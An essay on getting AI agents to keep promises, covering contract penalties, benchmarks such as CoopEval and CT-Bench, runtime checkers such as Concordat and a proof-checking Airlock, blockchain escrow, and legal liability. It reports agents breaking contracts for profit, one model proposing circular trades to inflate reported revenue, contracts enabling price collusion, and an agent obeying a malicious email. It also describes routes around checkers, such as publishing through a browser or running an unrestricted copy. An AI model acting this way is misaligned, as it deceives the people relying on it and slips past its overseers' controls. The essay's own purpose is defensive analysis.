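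Some objections to the simpler games don't apply to these results. The models were newer, the promises lasted for weeks, and the partner had done nothing to deserve a breach. But the models hadn't negotiated these contracts themselves, and they had no future business to lose. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when Sajja and colleagues told the models either not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again.

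Instructions therefore matter a great deal, which helps an owner who wants an honest agent. This helps W less, because R's owner writes R's instructions and W can't see them. If that owner tells R only to maximise profit, R may break promises even though the owner never asked it to.

There is less evidence about the newest models, and some of it concerns dishonesty other than broken promises. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate its reported revenue or income, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. If Claude had agreed, both agents could have kept every promise to each other and still misled anyone who read the accounts.

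## Using contracts and repeated dealings to make keeping promises worthwhile

W can't see R's instructions, so it can't be sure that R's owner told R to be honest. W can instead propose terms that make delivering the table more profitable for R's owner, so that R has a reason to deliver even if it cares only about profit. Suppose W pays 100 for the table and another client offers 200 for the same hour of R's time. R's owner would earn 100 more by breaking the promise. If a contract also makes R's owner pay W 120 for a missing table, the other job brings in only 80, compared with 100 for delivering the table.

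A client who offered 250 would still get R to break its promise, because R's owner would keep 130 after paying W. This may be acceptable, because if the missing table costs W less than 120, nobody ends up worse off than if R had delivered.

### How large the payment has to be

Take the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which an agent that breaks its promise alone gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Now add a contract under which an agent that breaks its promise pays the other an amount t. If both break their promises, the payments cancel out. R's number comes first:

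| | W keeps | W breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **R keeps** | 2 / 2 | t / 3 − t |
| **R breaks** | 3 − t / t | 1 / 1 |

If W keeps its promise, R gets 2 by keeping its own and 3 − t by breaking it. If W breaks its promise, R gets t by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. In both cases, R does better by keeping its promise if t is greater than 1. Both agents also have a reason to sign the contract, since each would get 2 with it and 1 without it.

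W may not always be able to show that R broke its promise. If W detects a breach with probability p, R expects to pay only p × t, so the condition becomes:

t > 1/p

The payment must exceed 2 if W detects half of all breaches, and 10 if it detects one in ten.

False alarms raise the threshold further. If an agent that keeps its promise still has to pay with probability q, the payment must exceed 1/(p − q), which is 2.5 when p is 50% and q is 10%. If agents that keep their promises are as likely to pay as agents that break them, no payment is large enough. R and W therefore need to agree on what counts as a kept promise before they agree on a penalty.

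### Contracts between agents that learn

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023; first released in 2022) brought such contracts into multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error, each trying to maximise its own reward. Its opening example is the game above, with a payment of 1.5 and with 3 subtracted from every payoff.

Researchers had already tried letting agents give each other part of their reward, but voluntary gifts don't change a game's equilibria. They had also let agents bind themselves to particular actions, but an agent agrees to that only if the actions benefit it in the original game. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only while somebody clears waste from a river, and agents earn reward only by eating apples, so no agent would bind itself to clean. With a contract, the agents that eat the apples can commit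 to giving part of their reward to the one that cleans.

The procedure has three steps:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for how much reward passes between the agents in each situation.
2. The other agents accept or reject it, and a single rejection blocks it.
3. The agents play the game and may choose any action, while the software adds or subtracts the payments.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this procedure maximizes the agents' total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that holds from every point in the game onward, so it can't depend on threats that an agent wouldn't carry out.

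The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The proposer must leave every other agent with at least what it would get by rejecting the contract, but can keep everything above that, so it does best by making the total payoff as large as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 4, and R would get 1 without a contract. W can propose a contract that makes both agents keep their promises and charges R a signing fee of 1. W then gets 3 and R gets 1, so R gains nothing by signing. A system designer can limit this unfairness by capping the payments, but this may lower the total.

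The proof also requires some strong conditions:

- Every agent can see the complete state of the game.
- Payments can depend on what each agent did, or on results that reveal who deviated.
- Payments can be as large as everything an agent could earn in the game.
- Only one agent may propose a contract. With two or more proposers, the outcome can be worse.

R and W don't meet the first condition, because neither can see the other's workload or instructions.

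The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. The researchers designed each type of contract by hand and let the agents choose one number, such as the payment for each piece of waste. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts produced the highest possible total payoff at every group size, far above the totals for agents that could only make gifts or had no mechanism.

Contracts worked less well in large games of Cleanup, where the agents had to judge a contract before they had learned how to act under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had agents first practise under random contracts, then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method nearly always did at least as well as training one central program to control every agent. The exception was a two-agent harvesting game, where agents that trained separately did best. That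 game had plenty of apples for both agents, which left little for a contract to improve.

### Four mechanisms compared

The agents in those experiments practised for a million steps or more. A language-model agent usually has to work out what to do from a description of the rules. *CoopEval* tests this with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and had the models play in mixed groups. They compared four mechanisms:

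- **Repetition:** the same agents play again and can see the last three rounds. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round and can see each new partner's recent history. A fuller version also includes the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** an agent can hand its decision to a program with a public rule, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect".
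- **Contracts:** agents pay each other amounts that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, and the agents voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if they all signed it.

In theory, each of the four mechanisms can make cooperation an equilibrium. With repetition, for example, suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma stop cooperating for good after the first breach. If there is an 80% chance of another round each time, an agent that always cooperates expects 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points in total. An agent that defects from the start gets 3 points in the first round and expects 4 more afterwards, or 7 in total. Cooperating has the higher expected total whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

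In practice, the mechanisms differed greatly. In this table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are rescaled from the reported payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
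| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the best average, mostly because they did well in the three-player public goods game. This is probably because an agent that stops contributing to punish one free rider also harms the third player, while a contract can penalize the free rider alone. In the trust game, repetition alone did better than contracts.

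An agent can also do badly even when the average across agents is good. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points and Claude 0.85, although each would have got 1 if nobody had contributed. Claude's result varied widely between repeats, but it shows that signing a contract can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

The researchers also tested the stag hunt, a game in which agents mainly need to coordinate. The models averaged 4.96 out of 5 with the simpler form of reputation and 4.33 with contracts, which seemed to confuse the two weakest models. If R and W only need to agree on a file format, a contract is probably not worth the trouble.

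### Why reputation did badly

Agents can cooperate through reputation if they follow a fairly simple rule. Every agent starts with a good label and gets a bad one if it defects against a partner with a good label. Agents cooperate only with partners that have good labels. An agent that defects to punish a cheat keeps its good label, because the cheat's label is already bad.

But all except the Gemini models defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before there was any history to judge. This gave their next partners a reason to distrust them. They then defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Punishing defection would have been useful if they had also rewarded cooperation. Instead, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so an agent gained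 little by building a good record.

An agent following the rule above needs the fuller history to know whether a past defection was a punishment, but the models did worse with it, scoring 0.23 compared with 0.32 without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the fuller history from three rounds to two raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54. The models may have had trouble using long, nested records.

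With the simpler history, the score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. This result is harder to explain, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

These results give little reason to expect R to keep its promises just because other clients can see its record. They don't rule out every reputation system, though, because the models had to interpret raw histories and weren't given a summary such as W's estimate of R's reliability.

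### When better-scoring models spread

The researchers also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best. Each model started with an equal share of the population, and over 1,000 steps the shares of the higher scorers grew, while the models stayed the same.

With no mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. GPT-4o had cooperated about half the time in most of the games, so the others exploited it and it died out. With repetition, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation and contracts it rose to about 1.00. Under these mechanisms, the models that failed to cooperate scored badly and lost their share. (The researchers couldn't make this calculation for reputation, because its scores depend on a changing mix of partners.)

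Selection therefore helps only once a mechanism has made cooperation profitable, and it takes time. If a company puts W into a market today, W will meet a mixture of models, so the results before selection better indicate what to expect. Selection can improve results most under repetition, and W can do some of the selecting itself by dropping suppliers that break their promises.

### What repeated dealings cost the owner

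In the catering simulation described earlier, models broke far fewer contracts when researchers told them they would deal with the same partner again or instructed them not to break a contract first, but they also earned less. When researchers did both, models acting as customers earned about as much as a program that always complied, while models acting as suppliers earned much less than such a program. As Sajja and colleagues point out, much of the models' earlier advantage had come from breaking contracts.

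An owner who considers only the profit from the current contract therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out. If the future business is real, the owner should include them. The models in the simulation never met their partners again, so the experiment shows only how they respond to being told about future business.

Repeated dealings also depend on agents reacting quickly to a breach. When a customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped supplying at once and lost nothing. Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 before it stopped, although suppliers started with only 20 or 40.

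### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

The contracts in *CoopEval* assign one number to each action. R and W would need to negotiate more detailed terms, which they could write in prose or in code. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared prose contracts with code contracts in a board game called CT-Bench.

Two players start in one corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. Entering a red square uses up a red chip, and entering a blue square uses up a blue one. Each player has two green chips, and the rest of their chips are all red for one player and all blue for the other. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, while a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing.

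Both players need help on some of the 80 boards, while on others only one or neither does. In the main version of the game, players help by promising to pay for each other's later moves, but they can break these promises when payment is due. A player that has already secured its own route to the goal has an obvious reason to break its promise.

Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

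- **Prose:** the negotiation itself is the contract. Before each move, another language model, the judge, reads the conversation and decides whether the contract covers that move.
- **Code for squares:** the judge turns the agreement into a list of squares, payers and colours. Both players confirm it, and software then transfers the chips automatically.
- **Code for points:** the players agree to share up to 20 of the points they get for finishing, and software transfers the points at the end.

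The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models, all with instructions to be selfish. In the main test, each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows the averages:

| Contract | Players signed | Both finished | Share of best possible total | Other promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 0.77 | 32% |
| Prose | 87% | 57% | 0.75 | 33% |
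| Code for points | 92% | 62% | 0.78 | 30% |
| Code for squares | 80% | 79% | 0.89 | 29% |

The last column covers promises players made outside the contract. Software carried out the terms of the coded contracts, so a player with enough chips couldn't break them. The code for squares helped by reducing the number of ordinary promises players needed by 38%, but it made almost no difference to how often they kept the rest. An owner therefore has little reason to expect one enforceable contract to make an agent more trustworthy in general.

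Contracts that shared points gave players an incentive to keep their promises, because each player could earn something when the other finished. On boards where one player controlled the last squares before the goal, that player broke 21% of its promises there with these contracts and 30% without them, a modest improvement.

Prose contracts did worst on boards where both players needed help. Both players finished 46% of the time with a prose contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded contract for squares. The prose contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, roughly 1.3 per player, but each player needed help with two. Players with prose contracts seem to have treated this incomplete agreement as enough. They proposed fewer than half as many extra deals as players with coded contracts, who usually went on to arrange more help. When they turned a deal down, they cited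 the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts.

Wyse and colleagues found only 3 mistakes in 1,155 moves that the judge had approved under prose contracts. The judge therefore rarely gave away chips wrongly, but the result doesn't show how often it refused a move that the contract covered.

The clearest case for contracts came from pairing different models on boards where both players needed help. When Qwen3-30B moved first and there were no contracts, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With contracts for squares written as code, Qwen averaged 65.2 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5.

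GPT-4.1 did better without a contract when its partner was Haiku, which kept every promise to it. When GPT-4.1 moved first, the pair's total fell from 130 without a contract to 120 with code for squares. A contract is therefore more useful when W has reason to distrust the supplier. It also helps more when delivery comes later than the promise. In a version where players swapped chips on the spot, code for squares raised the share of the best possible total only from 0.81 to 0.84.

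These are fairly old models, and most of them played each board only once with each type of contract. The players could also see the whole board and list every square that mattered, so the advantage of code may shrink in less predictable settings. R and W, for example, can't list everything that might go wrong with a table.

### Collecting the payment

In all of these contract experiments, software transfers the points or chips. Christoffersen and colleagues note that their framework has no concept of breaking a contract, because the payments are part of the reward that agents try to maximise. R's owner, however, can sign a contract and then refuse to pay the penalty, unless a court, a marketplace or some technical safeguard can force the payment.

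R's owner could pay a deposit in advance, but the penalty can then be no larger than the deposit. If the deposit is 120 and the gain from breaking the promise is 100, W has to detect more than 83% of breaches (100/120) to deter them. If W detects only half, the deposit must exceed 200. Even an honest small company may not be able to set aside that much for each client.

A penalty also doesn't replace the missing work. In CT-Bench, a player immediately scored zero if it couldn't provide a chip it had promised in code. This penalty strongly discourages overpromising, but it doesn't get the other player onto the square. Similarly, bankrupting R's owner at 14:00 wouldn't give W a table.

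### Gaps in the terms

The contracts that language models write also tend to be incomplete. In the catering simulation, models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but without specific instructions they never included a clause covering what would happen if a delivery fell short. Such a clause could have let the supplier send a substitute, make up the shortfall later or accept a smaller payment.

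About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than having no deal. The problem was worst when prices, spoilage and losses were hard to predict. In one such setting, only three of the nine combinations of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides.

The models added clauses for such events when told to, but this did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil. Although the experiment didn't test this, a company that uses W could instead supply a standard contract that covers the likely problems, such as a database failure, and leave W to negotiate the price and the deadline.

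### Contracts that harm outsiders

A contract that benefits everyone who signs it can still harm someone else. Suppose R and its rival Q agree that if either sells a table for less than 150, it must pay 100 to the other. This works like a penalty for breaking a promise to W, but it stops the suppliers from undercutting each other, so W pays more.

*CoopEval* contains a similar case, the traveler's dilemma, which it describes as two sellers choosing prices, with the cheaper seller gaining customers. "Cooperation" means that both choose the highest price. Contracts raised the models' score in this game from 0.06 to 0.71, an outcome that would be bad for customers. This shows that contracts would help models fix prices, but not that models would do so knowingly, because the prompts mentioned only numbers. *CoopEval* warns that cooperation can amount to collusion when the agents disregard others.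 The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues has the same limitation, because the total it maximises includes only the agents in the game.

Sellers may not even need a contract to keep prices high. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that pricing agents based on language models can arrive at prices above the competitive level without human direction, and that intent in the usual sense may be impossible to show. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) considers the objection that the evidence comes from simplified experiments and may not apply to markets with many firms or rapid change. This objection is reasonable for unspoken collusion, which can collapse as soon as one seller cuts its price, but it is weaker for an enforced contract, because a seller that cuts its price has to pay.

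A contract can also harm someone further along the chain. If the other client's offer is still open, R could pay W 60 to release it from its promise of the table. R's owner would end up with 140 instead of 100, and W would get 60 for doing nothing. E would get no report and have no claim against either of them, unless it had already made W promise not to release R without its consent. A marketplace that enforces contracts could protect outsiders more generally by refusing to enforce any that set minimum prices or pay an agent to let a third party down. It would need to see the terms, so it would have good reason to require agents to register any contract they want enforced.

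## Blocking a breach while the agent acts

W can't be sure that a penalty is large enough to deter R, because it doesn't know what R's other clients are offering. A penalty also does little about unintended breaches, such as a model sending a file to the wrong address because it followed instructions in a malicious email. The alternative is to put a program between the agent and its tools. Before each action takes effect, the program checks it against the agreement and blocks it if it is forbidden, however much R's other clients offer.

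Blocking can enforce a promise not to do something much more easily than a promise to do something. R's promise of a table requires R to act, so the running example needs two promises of the other kind. W has promised E not to publish the report without E's approval, and R has promised W to spend no more than 50 of W's money on database fees.

### Withholding tools

The simplest way to stop W from publishing too early is to withhold the publishing tool until E approves. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that does this. A developer divides a job into stages and specifies which tools the model may use at each stage and which stage each tool leads to. On every turn, the library gives the model only the tools for the current stage. If the model calls another tool anyway, the library returns an error instead of running it. The developer can also reserve a decision for a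 person, so that the model can ask for approval but can't grant it.

Sikaroudi tested the library on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an airline's customer-service agent deals with customers played by another language model. Before changing a booking, the agent must describe the change and get an explicit "yes". The standard agent has this rule only in its instructions. The Concordat agent gets the tools that change bookings only when the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". To test the rule under pressure, Sikaroudi had the customers answer the first request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking", and say yes only if the agent asked again.

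| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |

The zero violation counts follow from the design, because the same test for "yes" unlocks the tools and determines what counts as a violation. The standard agents' violation rate is more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer message that preceded each of 49 of the unconfirmed changes. In 47 cases the customer had confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead". With cooperative customers, the standard agent on Haiku made every change after a clear yes, so a test with only such customers would have found no violations by it.

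The benchmark's own scoring missed most of these violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because the bookings ended up as the customer wanted. E could miss a breach in the same way if W published a good report without asking.

Neither difference in runs passed is statistically significant, but in 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard Haiku agent passed, the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then added instructions telling the agent to restate the change and ask again. The GPT-4.1 agent with these instructions transferred fewer customers than the standard one (7 against 11), but this is hard to attribute to the instructions because the model had also changed.

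Checking for a keyword is a crude test of consent, because "yes, but not that one" would unlock the tools too. A yes unlocks every tool that changes a booking, and nothing in this set-up checks that the agent makes the change the customer agreed to. Similarly, W could get E's approval for one draft and publish another.

### Budgets and stopping rules

A list of tools can't express R's limit of 50, because that limit depends on amounts. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) deals with limits like this. It cites a research system in which two agents got stuck for eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. Its contract has seven parts: the input, the required output, the skills the agent may use, the resources it may consume, the time allowed, the success criteria and the conditions for stopping.

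Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract if:

sum of the weights of the criteria it meets ≥ threshold

Suppose W weights having 40 figures at 0.5, having a source for each at 0.3, and sending a spreadsheet at 0.2, with a threshold of 0.8. R could then fulfil the contract by sending the figures and sources as a scanned page that W's software can't read. If W needs all three, it should set the threshold to 1.

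After each action, a monitor outside the agent adds up what the agent has used so far and halts it if it has reached a limit. Ye and Tan present this as a replacement for sanctions, because many language-model agents exist for a single task and can't be punished afterward, though their owners remain. If R hires helpers, the budgets it gives them can't add up to more than its own, so giving one helper 30 of the 50 leaves R with 20.

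But the monitor gets the token count for a model call only after the call finishes, so this kind of contract can't block the call that breaks the limit, only the next one. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

Ye and Tan ran four experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are now old models:

- On 70 programming problems, agents with a contract used an average of 3,461 tokens and those without used 34,606. They solved 52.9% and 60.0% of the problems, a difference that could be chance.
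- On 50 research topics, three agents shared a budget, and the amounts handed out never exceeded the total.
- On 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts cut token use by 23% with similar quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.
- On 50 logic puzzles, agents with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%.

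In the first experiment, the contract limited agents to three rounds of revision instead of six and also included repeated reminders of their remaining budget, so we can't tell how much of the 90% saving came from the hard limits and how much from the reminders. The puzzles show the drawback of a tight limit, which could affect W too. A monitor that halts R at 13:50 protects W's money but could leave W without the table it needs to write about.

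### Demanding a proof for each action

To block an overrun instead of merely noticing it, the software needs to know before a call the most that the call could cost. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, generalise this to any condition that the parties can state precisely. Before each action, the agent has to prove that the action can't break the agreement. For R and W, it would work like this:

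1. W and R's owner sign a contract in a formal language. It has clauses that must hold at every moment (fees stay within 50, and W's files go only to the named database), a goal (a table of 40 figures, each matching a database record) and a deadline.
2. W's payment of 100 goes to the Airlock, a program that holds it in escrow until the work is done. Both sides first verify which software the Airlock is running, using evidence from the computer's hardware.
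3. R runs inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the tools in the contract.
4. For every tool call, R supplies a proof that the clauses will hold throughout the call.
5. The Airlock works out for itself what R has to prove, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise it returns the reason, and R can try something else.
6. When R proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays R's owner without asking W. If time is running out, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds W.

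What R has to prove in step 4 is roughly this:

for every situation consistent with what R can see, every outcome the call could have satisfies the clauses

Suppose R has spent 30 and wants to run a search that costs at most 15. R can easily prove that it will stay within its limit, since 30 + 15 = 45. Now suppose an earlier search may still produce a charge of up to 8 that R can't see yet. R has to include that charge, and 30 + 8 + 15 = 53 exceeds the limit. No valid proof exists, so the Airlock refuses the search, even if the charge would never have arrived. R can look for a cheaper search or wait until the charge is settled. R must also show that the contract's description of the tool covers this call. Otherwise, R could prove anything about a call for which the contract describes no outcomes.

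The usual alternative is a list of rules about which calls to permit, and whoever writes the list has to foresee every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. Here the parties state only what must remain true, and the agent has to prove that its call will keep it true. Finding a proof can be hard but checking one is easy, so the untrusted agent does the difficult part. Because the world can change while R is working on its proof, the proof has to cover any change that could happen within a set number of the Airlock's steps. The proof expires after that many steps.

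In the main example, which is invented, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the contract requires a rating of at least 7 from a language model that both sides chose in advance. The model rates the hotel 5, and asking again returns the same recorded answer. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the family's passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks this because only the consulate may receive the passport. The agent then claims its fee before the visa has come through, and the Airlock blocks that too. It blocks all three actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the malicious email, because no valid proof exists for any of them.

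### What the theorem guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove four things about a standard contract with a deadline, for any agent, however hostile. The protection the parties specified holds from when the contract starts until it closes. The Airlock settles the contract only if the goal had been reached when settlement began, and terminates it only if one of the agreed reasons applied. Either settlement or termination begins by the deadline.

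None of the assumptions concerns the agent's honesty or competence, but they ask a lot of everything else:

- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs, and the Airlock runs as specified.
- The Airlock's own steps, such as starting the contract and giving refunds, keep to the clauses.
- The description of each tool includes everything that could happen while the tool runs.
- The Airlock's records match the world.
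- The clauses are strong enough to give the protection the parties specified.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, but they haven't tested the system with working agents. They say a test should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and how much overhead the system adds compared with other safeguards. They insist on counting completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that refused every call would record no violations but complete no tasks. Language models now find formal proofs in large numbers, so I expect writing the contracts to be harder than finding the proofs.

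The framework also covers only one acting agent, so it can bind R to W but not yet R, W and E together.

### Escrow and the outside fact

An escrow can work without proofs if somebody else decides when to release the money. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, the holder is a smart contract, a program that keeps the money and pays it out under fixed rules. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes such a program as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard version for jobs between agents, with a client, a provider and an evaluator:

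| Event | State of the job | Who gets the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| W creates the job and names R and an evaluator | Open | W still has it |
| W deposits the payment | Funded | The program holds it |
| R submits a reference to the table | Submitted | The program holds it |
| The evaluator accepts the work | Completed | R, minus any fees |
| The evaluator rejects the work | Rejected | W |
| The job expires without a verdict | Expired | W |

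Once W has deposited the money, it can't take it back on its own before the job expires, so R can start work without relying on W to pay. R can't collect the money without the evaluator's approval. After the job expires, anyone can trigger the refund, even if R has already submitted the table. If the job expires at 14:00 and R submits at 13:59, W may end up with both the table and the money. An expiry time of 14:30 would give the evaluator time to reach a verdict, and the evaluator could still check that R submitted by 14:00.

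The program receives only a short code that identifies the file, so it can't check whether the 40 figures are right. A source that reports facts from outside the blockchain to a smart contract is called an oracle, and here the evaluator has that job. If W is the evaluator, it can reject a good table and keep both the table and the money. Another program could count the figures but couldn't check whether they are true. For a pure calculation, R could submit a cryptographic proof that it ran the calculation correctly, but the hospital statistics could still be wrong if the database was wrong.

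That leaves a third party as the evaluator, and it may be dishonest. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, lists four ways a provider can corrupt the evaluation: bribe the evaluator, flood the selection pool with fake evaluators, secretly own the evaluator, or slip in a malicious one when the evaluator is assigned. Under the proposed standard, the evaluator's verdict is final.

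A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion thread suggests following the majority of three reviewers, and *TessIndex* (2026) similarly releases payment only after several verifiers agree. This helps against a single corrupt reviewer, but less against mistakes that reviewers share because they run on the same model. Another proposal in the *ERC-8183* thread would make evaluators deposit money that they lose if they are consistently wrong. This brings back the original problem, because somebody has to establish that they were wrong.

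Crapis and colleagues recommend deposits or reputation for valuable jobs, and suggest ERC-8004, a public registry of agents and their ratings, as a source of reputation. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that registry on three blockchains up to May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, they flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. The median cost of making or ruining a reputation was less than six cents. One extreme rating would have been enough to reduce the score of an agent with 1,552 almost perfect ratings to zero. W shouldn't choose an evaluator based on its reputation in this registry.

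Formal proof doesn't remove the problem either. *Lean-Verified Handshake*, which proves results about commitments between AI agents, has to assume explicitly that the outside reporter is truthful. In the travel example, the parties agree to treat the chosen model's rating as the truth, but their agreement doesn't make the rating accurate. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model, just as R could format a table to get a higher rating from an evaluator. R and W would do better to make payment depend on something that can be checked against a record, such as whether each figure matches a signed response from the database. W would then decide beforehand whether it trusts the database.

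### Promises that resist formal statement

W owes E a report, and E presumably wants a good one. A contract can require 2,000 words by 16:00, with every figure taken from R's table, but W could meet these conditions with a bad report. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every booking could pass the check and the trip would still be useless.

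They suggest using other agents to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for bad outcomes the contract would allow. That seems worth trying, but nobody has shown it works. For now, it makes more sense to enforce a few clear prohibitions this way, such as the spending limit and the ban on early publication, and let E judge the report.

### Other routes to the same action

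A prohibition also fails if the agent can get around the checker. Concordat could hide W's publishing tool, but W can still publish the report if it has a web browser and the password to the site. The Airlock has to keep passwords and payment details away from R for the same reason, and the restriction has to cover any helper program R starts.

Some routes to a breach are easy to overlook. If R's model runs on another company's servers, everything R reads goes to that company before R makes any tool call. This breaks a clause that keeps W's files private, unless the parties count the company as a permitted recipient. R's owner can also run a second copy of R outside the Airlock, where the contract doesn't restrict it.

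Both sides have to trust the checker as well. Mistakes are easier to find if the proof checker is small and the Airlock's code is open. The evidence from the hardware helps W confirm that R's owner hasn't substituted a different program, though W still has to trust the hardware.

### Preventing and compelling

Even if all of this works perfectly, the checker cannot make R produce the table. If R does nothing, it makes no forbidden call, spends none of W's money and sends W's files nowhere, so the checker has nothing to refuse and the table is not ready at 14:00.

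A program that controls an agent's actions can stop it from breaking a prohibition by refusing the action that would break it. The program can't make the agent keep a promise to deliver, because the agent breaks that promise by failing to act, and refusing calls can't produce the missing one. The theorem has the same limit, since it doesn't guarantee that R will ever reach the goal, or even that a payment will go through once R has proved that it reached the goal. The Airlock enforces the deadline only in the sense that it doesn't let the contract stay open past 14:00, which it can do by starting a refund. Concordat checks that every stage has a permitted route to an end, but it can't make the model take it.

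Software can compel a promised action when it can carry out the action itself. For example, once the 100 that W promised to pay is in escrow, the payment no longer depends on W's cooperation. R can't deposit the table at noon, because the table doesn't exist yet. But R could deposit each figure as it finds it, and the software could send W whatever it holds at 14:00. Nobody has tested this arrangement, but if R stopped work at 13:45, W might have 30 figures instead of none.

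The checker could also stop R from accepting other work until the table is finished. This would remove the temptation of a better offer if R's owner had no other copy of R to give the job to, but R could still crash or work too slowly. Escrow alone wouldn't stop R's owner from taking the other client's offer of 200, so W would still need a penalty. A refund also leaves E without a report at 16:00. According to *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), existing specifications for agents don't make any party financially answerable for a result that never arrives.

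## Who answers when an agent's promise is broken

Suppose the table reaches W at 15:10 instead of 14:00, and W sends E the report at 17:10. E had a client who would have paid 500 for an edited version by 17:00, but the client has bought one elsewhere. E's owner wants to know whether either of the other two companies has to compensate it for the lost 500.

### Why punishing the agent achieves little

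A court can't usefully fine R, because R owns nothing. Any account R can spend from belongs to its owner, so the owner would pay. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit adds in *Agentic AI Part II* that AI agents can't appear in court and probably won't count as legal persons with liabilities of their own.

Deleting R wouldn't hurt its owner much either, because the owner can start another copy within minutes under a new name. If R existed only for this task, it stopped running at 15:10 and there is nothing left to delete. A threat of punishment might influence R if R read it before the deadline, but R's owner writes its instructions and could tell it to ignore threats.

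A claimant has to find a person or a company to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that the law has always worked this way with nonhuman legal persons. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers can have legal personality, but each has human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute or replace. AI agents act without any legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a responsible human. Rajagopalan concludes that giving agents legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient.

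### Whether R's promise binds R's owner

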